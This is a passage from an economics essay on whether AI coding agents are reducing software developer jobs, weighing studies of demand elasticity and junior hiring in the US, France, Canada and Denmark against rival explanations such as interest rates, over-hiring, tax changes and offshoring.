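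It also assumes that prices fall as far as labour costs do. If developers' pay makes up only half the price of software, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 1.54 times as much, and the number of programmers falls from 100 to 77. Companies may also keep the savings. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that manufacturing, construction and services firms in a Banque de France survey expected larger productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices.

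### Whether people want more software

So far, demand for software in the United States has grown fast enough that the number of developer jobs has kept rising. The economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. He estimates that real software output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 3.9% over the previous two decades. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers even though each one produced more.

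These figures don't isolate the elasticity, since companies would probably have bought more software in these years even if prices hadn't changed. Malo and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of app marketplaces, which found more new applications after AI coding tools arrived but no matching rise in total use. If people don't use the extra software, it won't earn enough to employ many programmers.

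Demand can also stop responding to price. Bessen gives the example of cloth, which machines made much cheaper during the 19th century. People bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for decades. By the middle of the 20th century, people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer increased sales enough to protect jobs. Bessen sees no sign yet that demand for software has reached this point.

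### Slower growth, and fewer jobs for the young

Other US data show that growth in programming jobs has slowed markedly. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to track occupations that need a lot of programming. These occupations employ nearly 6 million people, including software developers, database administrators and some scientists. The number of people in them grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year from then until early 2026.

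Part of the slowdown came from weak growth in the industries that employ coders. To account for this, Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve calculated how many coders there would be if they had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. Relative to that benchmark, growth was still about 3 percentage points a year slower than before ChatGPT, which adds up to roughly 500,000 missing jobs over three years. Many of these people would have found work in other occupations, so Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Other definitions of a coder usually also showed a slowdown, but about half of those estimates were not statistically significant.

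At 1% growth a year, coding jobs as a whole would have increased by fewer than 200,000 since ChatGPT's release, less than half the increase Bessen reports for software developers alone. If both figures are right, the number of other coding jobs must have fallen. Some of the new developers may be people who used to have a different job title.

Job advertisements fell much more sharply than employment. According to Crane and Soto, openings for software developers on the job site Indeed dropped by more than half over 2022 and 2023. They were mostly flat from 2024 and had begun to edge up by March 2026.

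The clearest losses are among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations in five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

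From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mainly cut back on hiring, and young people already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them.

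Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. In October 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, still showed a large decline for this age group, modest declines for the next-youngest developers, and growth for older ones.

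The 19% gap may not apply to the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with a large government survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 percentage points in the payroll data and only 2 in the survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Many programmers work in these industries, so the payroll data are probably a better guide to their prospects than to those of young people in general.

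### France, Canada and Denmark

The French pattern is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

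Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Anyone who examines only the exposed jobs can therefore mistake a weak job market for the young for an effect of AI.

Danish research casts some doubt on whether AI is replacing junior staff directly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study there that found the same age pattern, but no link between changes at a firm and whether it encouraged staff to use AI. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, firms that encouraged its use should have changed more. A US study did find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't, but adopters probably differ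 from other firms in many ways.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes companies hire less. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI hardly changed. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Their sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on software companies.

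Over-hiring is a stronger explanation for programmers. Software companies expanded fast during the pandemic, then people went back to spending money offline. Crane and Soto found that by 2025, employment in industries with many coders was about where it would have been if pre-pandemic growth had continued, which fits a return to normal after a hiring spree. Over-hiring could explain why those industries stopped growing, but not why coders became a smaller share of their workers.

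Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in exposed jobs generally, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose during the pandemic but was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It then fell about 17 percentage points below that level.

US tax rules also changed in 2022. Companies had been able to deduct research and development costs, including developers' pay, immediately, but now had to spread the deduction over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only part of their pay in the first year, so it would owe tax on money it had already spent.

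Research is divided on whether this reduced spending. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown for coders in industries that employ few of them, where the tax change should matter less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results also hold when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. That suggests the tax rule didn't cause the wider pattern, but it doesn't rule out an effect on software developers, because the test excludes them.

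Offshoring is the hardest explanation to test because the jobs that are easiest to move abroad, those done remotely on a computer, are often also the most exposed to AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes the same overlap in France, where junior hiring in office jobs fell by 28%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people also fared worse in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, and concluded that outsourcing and remote work can't explain everything. But another study, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work did account for the fall in junior hiring. Neither result settles the question for developers, nearly all of whom could work remotely.

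Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI halved, from 18 to 9 points. Graduates may have done worse for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

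The timing suggests that AI had little to do with the early fall in developer hiring. Most of the drop in job advertisements came in 2022 and 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes. Crane and Soto found that coder employment fell clearly behind their benchmark only in mid-2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in AI-exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier falls mostly to other causes. AI has probably contributed to weak junior hiring since then, but these studies can't show how much.

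Companies' own explanations don't help much. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that employers sometimes cite AI to cover other reasons for redundancies.

### How the work is changing

Programmers' work can change a great deal even if the number of programmers doesn't change much. Reviewing code already took noticeable time in METR's first trial, when the models wrote much less of it. Malo and colleagues cite research on open-source projects in which an AI assistant increased both contributions and the coordination they required. In another study they cite, developers sped up at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way.

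Programmers also spend more effort specifying what they want and deciding how to test it, as Carlini did with his compiler. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation made no physical sense. A programmer without training in physics might have accepted it, so knowing the subject may become more valuable relative to knowing the programming language.

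OpenAI's researchers already routinely run several agents at once, and the number they can run is then limited by their attention. If each agent needs ten minutes of instructions and checking every hour, six agents take up the whole hour. Faster agents won't help unless they also need less supervision.

Programmers now ask each other far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. They posted 986 new questions in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level, according to Malo and colleagues. The site had been declining for years before ChatGPT, but programmers presumably now ask a model many of the questions they would once have posted there.

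Some customers have started building tools they would once have bought. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In it, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. Purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment.

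Writing replacement software is only part of its cost. Suppose a company pays $400 a month for a scheduling tool, or $14,400 over three years. An agent writes a substitute for $500, staff spend $3,000 worth of time checking it, and hosting and maintenance cost $250 a month. The substitute costs $12,500 over the same period, which saves $1,900, so a single failure that costs $2,000 to fix would erase the saving. If the agent wrote the code for free, the company would save only $500 more.

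Employment statistics may not show this change in who makes software. If an accountant builds a scheduling tool instead of buying one, the company that sells such tools may need fewer developers, but the accountant is still counted as an accountant. The number of professional programmers could then fall while the number of people making software rises.

### What a longer time horizon predicts about jobs

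The time horizon gives some indication of which programming tasks will become cheap. It doesn't provide an estimate of how much of a programmer's week those tasks take up, how far prices will fall or how much more software people will buy. Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would therefore not be enough to predict whether employment will rise or fall.

The past year shows how loosely capability and employment are connected. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured grew from about 2 hours to more than 16. Over the same period, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' gap for young workers widened from 15% to 19%. That is about 0.4 points a month, slightly slower than the average of nearly 0.5 a month from November 2022 to July 2025. An eightfold rise in the horizon didn't bring any visible acceleration in the employment gap. (The 2025 paper's headline figure of 16% used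 a different calculation, so it isn't comparable with the 19%.)

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines software engineering because AI's capabilities are most advanced there. The lack of mass layoffs among software engineers is good evidence against predictions of immediate collapse. It is much weaker evidence that AI won't replace them later, because agents became reliable enough for many programmers' daily work only around the end of 2025.

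Employers need time to respond. In Genre and Parpais's French survey, 67% of firms used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those firms reported productivity gains so far. A company that hasn't saved any time yet has little reason to change its staffing.

When companies do respond by cutting recruitment, total employment falls only gradually. Suppose a company has 100 programmers, and each year ten leave and ten juniors join. If it starts hiring only five juniors a year, junior hiring halves at once, but the company still has 95 programmers after one year and 85 after three. An effect of AI would therefore appear in junior hiring well before it appeared in total employment.

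The shortage also moves up the age groups. People who failed to get a programming job at 23 in 2023 were missing from the pool of experienced 26-year-old programmers in 2026. ADP Research reports that in July 2026, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs. Some of that difference may come from hiring cuts that companies made years earlier, when the models were much weaker.

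Companies can also act too early. Crane and Soto point out that when hiring and firing are expensive, a firm that expects AI to replace some of its staff may freeze hiring before AI has saved it any labour. If the expected savings don't arrive, it will have to start hiring again and will find fewer programmers with two or three years' experience.
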